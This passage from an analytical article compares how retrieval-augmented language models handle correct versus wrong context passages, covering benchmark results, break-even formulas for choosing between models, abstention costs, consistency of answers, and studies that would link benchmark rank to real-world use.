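| FreshQA | 96.3 / 2.3 | 93.7 / 26.3 | 9.8% |
| PopQA | 97.7 / 11.0 | 97.0 / 48.3 | 1.8% |
| NaturalQA | 88.7 / 10.3 | 82.0 / 50.0 | 14.4% |
| TriviaQA | 96.0 / 12.3 | 96.3 / 48.0 | Helps at any share |
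| ClashEval | 85.3 / 12.0 | 89.3 / 25.3 | Helps at any share |

On RedditQA, the warning lowered the score by 4.5 points when the passages were right and raised it by 66.5 points when they were wrong. The smaller losses may be partly noise, so the thresholds in the last column are only rough.

The warning helped Llama-3-8B less. When asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, the model correctly recalled his years in Chicago but chose Philadelphia because the false passage contained specific details. Huang and colleagues attribute such failures partly to weaker reasoning. They then trained the model to prefer reasoning that led to the right source. After this training, its accuracy on RedditQA with wrong passages was 71.6%, compared with 43.8% when it reasoned step by step without the training.

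Situated faithfulness averages a model's accuracy with correct passages and its accuracy with wrong ones, giving both equal weight. This makes it a fair test of a skill, but the average matches expected accuracy only in a system where half the passages are wrong. Few developers would accept that many wrong passages, so they need a way to weight the two scores for their own documents.

### Calculating the break-even point

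Suppose a developer must choose between two hypothetical models. Model F follows passages closely and scores 98% with correct passages and 15% with wrong ones. Model R resists more and scores 93% and 55%. If a share q of the passages is wrong, then

F's accuracy = 0.98(1 − q) + 0.15q = 0.98 − 0.83q

R's accuracy = 0.93(1 − q) + 0.55q = 0.93 − 0.38q

The two are equal when 0.05 = 0.45q, so R is better once q exceeds about 11%. In general,

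break-even share = R's loss on right passages ÷ (R's loss on right passages + R's gain on wrong passages)

With 5% of passages wrong, F scores 93.9% and R 91.1%. With 20% wrong, F scores 81.4% and R 85.4%.

Pham and Tran prove that the score of any method that treats passages the same way in every deployment changes linearly with the share of passages that are right, so a method that is best at one share may not be best at another. They tested this with questions whose context they could make right or wrong without changing the question. Among existing methods, those that relied on the model's memory did best when most contexts were wrong, and those that followed the context did best when most were right.

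In their run on ClashEval, the ranking depended heavily on the mix of altered and unaltered documents. They scored each method by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, counting abstentions as zero. About 89% of the documents contained altered answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, a method that ignored the document scored −9.5, ahead of their own system at −29.1, largely because it abstained on 62% of questions. On the unaltered documents alone, it trailed their system by 53.9 points.

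To use the formula, a developer has to estimate q by checking real questions and their retrieved passages. If, hypothetically, 10 of 200 passages supported a wrong answer, the estimate would be 5% with a margin of error of about 3 points, which would favour F. A higher q wouldn't be enough to favour R, because R's 55% depends on its being able to answer correctly from memory. Pham and Tran also tested yes-or-no questions on housing law, which Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got wrong 60% of the time from memory. On these questions, their system, which weighs the model's knowledge against the context, scored 2.0, while the same model scored 11.4 when it simply read the context.

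### Changing the goal or the cost of errors

The calculation changes when the user wants to know what the document says. A "wrong" passage is then one that departs from what the model learned, such as an unusual clause in a contract, and the passage's answer is the correct one. Suppose F gives that answer on 83% of such passages and R on 40%. Their scores become

F's fidelity = 0.98 − 0.15q

R's fidelity = 0.93 − 0.53q

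F is more accurate than R at every value of q. If a fifth of the clauses are unusual, F's answers are correct for 95% of the clauses and R's for only about 82%. For this user, the counterfactual ranking correctly places F above R.

When the goal is truth, a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer. A scoring rule can reflect this by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, and −c for a wrong answer. If neither model abstains, c doesn't affect the break-even point, because every answer that isn't correct scores −c. The value of c matters once one model abstains more than the other.

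Suppose F never abstains, and R abstains on 5% of right passages and 25% of wrong ones. Suppose also that R answers wrongly on 2% of right passages and 20% of wrong ones. The break-even share is then 0.05 ÷ (0.45 + 0.65c).

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Share of wrong passages above which R is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.7% |

*Hypothetical values.*

For a drug-dose service where a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, R would be the better choice if even one passage in a hundred were wrong.

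Under the same scoring, a model should answer rather than abstain if the probability p that its answer is correct satisfies p > c ÷ (1 + c). The threshold is 50% when c is 1, which is the rule Pham and Tran use, and 90% when c is 9. A model can apply such a rule only if its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### What an average score leaves out

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose both answer 80% of questions correctly, but one is always right on the same 80%, while the other has an 80% chance of being right on any question each time it is asked. If three colleagues ask the second model the same question, the chance that all three get the right answer is about 51%. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) warns that adherence to the context can vary in this way between samples, so a single response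 doesn't establish how a model usually behaves. Testers should repeat and reword each item, then report how often the answer changes.

Errors are also easier to manage when people can predict them. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared models within several families on whether errors matched people's sense of difficulty, whether models avoided tasks they couldn't do, and whether answers stayed stable under different prompts. Models generally did better on questions that people found easy. But making models larger and training them further did not produce a range of easy tasks where users could count on the model to be right or on a person to catch its mistakes. In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, José Hernández-Orallo, one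 of the researchers, named this mismatch with human expectations as a main concern.

The study doesn't test Ming and colleagues' inference about smaller models, because whether people can predict a model's errors is a separate question from whether the model follows its context. A small model could follow every passage and still fail in ways its users don't expect.

The *Nature* study covers models that are now old, but Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. They call these examples anecdotal, so the examples show that the problems persisted in late 2024 but not how common they were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed these problems despite its strong FaithEval results.

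Abstention needs to be measured separately. In FaithEval, the model that ranked first on false passages ranked last on unanswerable ones. Zhang and colleagues sort responses into abstentions, correct answers and wrong answers. If a model answers correctly after they have removed the evidence, they treat this as a possible sign that it used stored knowledge. A user who wants the truth might welcome that answer, but an auditor who has to trace every statement to a document could not accept it.

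Luo and colleagues also varied the stakes of the task. They expected a careful model to comply less and flag conflicts more when, for example, a false health claim was going into an official leaflet instead of private notes. None of the five models changed its behaviour in the expected direction on every comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and, when it complied, corrected the false claim more often than the other models did. Both approaches can protect readers, but refusing also leaves them without a leaflet.

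### Evidence that would link rank to use

A benchmark rank is useful to a developer if it predicts how models behave in a working system. To test that, researchers could put several ranked models behind the same search program and give them the same real questions. Experts would judge whether each retrieved passage was right, what the user needed, and whether the response was acceptable. The researchers could then rank the models by how many of their responses were acceptable and compare that ranking with the benchmark's, separately for uses that call for fidelity and uses that call for truth. With only eight models, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level (our calculation).

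The experiments with FaithEval, ClashEval and MedCounterFact only examine test answers, so they don't establish this link. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a team's account of its entry in a shared evaluation of scientific question answering, comes somewhat closer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than the team's own pipeline on the official leaderboard, but lower on automatic measures of how well the supplied documents supported their answers. GPT-5.5 was good at picking out the relevant documents, but the details in its answers typically came from elsewhere. A model can therefore rank high even when its answers are poorly grounded in the documents. However, the evaluation covered only one task, used automatic scoring, and didn't measure whether ungrounded answers harmed anyone who relied on them.

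Better benchmarks would also help such a study. *FutureBench* (2026) first records what each model can answer without a passage, then supplies passages of different quality under prompts that prioritize different sources. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) separates accuracy on the supplied document from how a model responds when the key evidence changes. Researchers could check which of these scores best predicts acceptable responses in use, instead of assuming that the counterfactual score does.

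A developer with two candidate models can measure the behaviour directly, without waiting for that research, by running both on a few hundred logged questions with the product's own prompt and documents. McNemar's test can then show whether one model gives acceptable responses more often than the other.
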